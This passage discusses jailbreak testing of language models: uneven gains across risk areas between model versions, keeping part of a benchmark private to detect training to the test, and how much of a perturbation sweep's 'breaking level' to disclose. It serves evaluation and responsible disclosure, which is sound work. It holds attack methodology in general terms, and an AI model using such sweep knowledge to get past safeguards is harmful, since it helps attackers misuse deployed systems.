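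A model can improve in one area without improving in others. Timm and colleagues found that the number of universal jailbreaks for biology in the expert-built set fell from 10 to zero between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, while the other four areas had similar or higher numbers. They don't say why. Judging the newer model on biology alone would therefore be misleading.

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. A tester could do the same with part of a sweep by publishing one scale for others to reproduce and keeping a second one private as a check. If a new model improves much more on the public scale than on the private one, the developer has probably trained to the public scale, deliberately or not.

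Publishing the breaking level creates a different risk, because it shows an attacker where to start. In the invented sweep, someone who knew that the ASR peaked at level 4 could skip the other six levels. The level number is of little use without the tool that defines it, and an attacker with the tool could find the peak in a few dozen attempts anyway. The risk is greater when a report combines the type of perturbation, its exact settings and examples that worked.

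A sensible compromise is to give the developer the full results first, allow time for a fix, and then publish the aggregate curve and the analysis method without the perturbed texts. FAR.AI took a similar approach to its transcripts, sharing the unredacted versions only with the affected companies. Outside researchers can request the texts under an agreement to check the result. Withholding the threshold altogether would protect users less than it seems to, because a determined attacker could rediscover it with little effort, while customers would have to decide whether to rely on the model without it.
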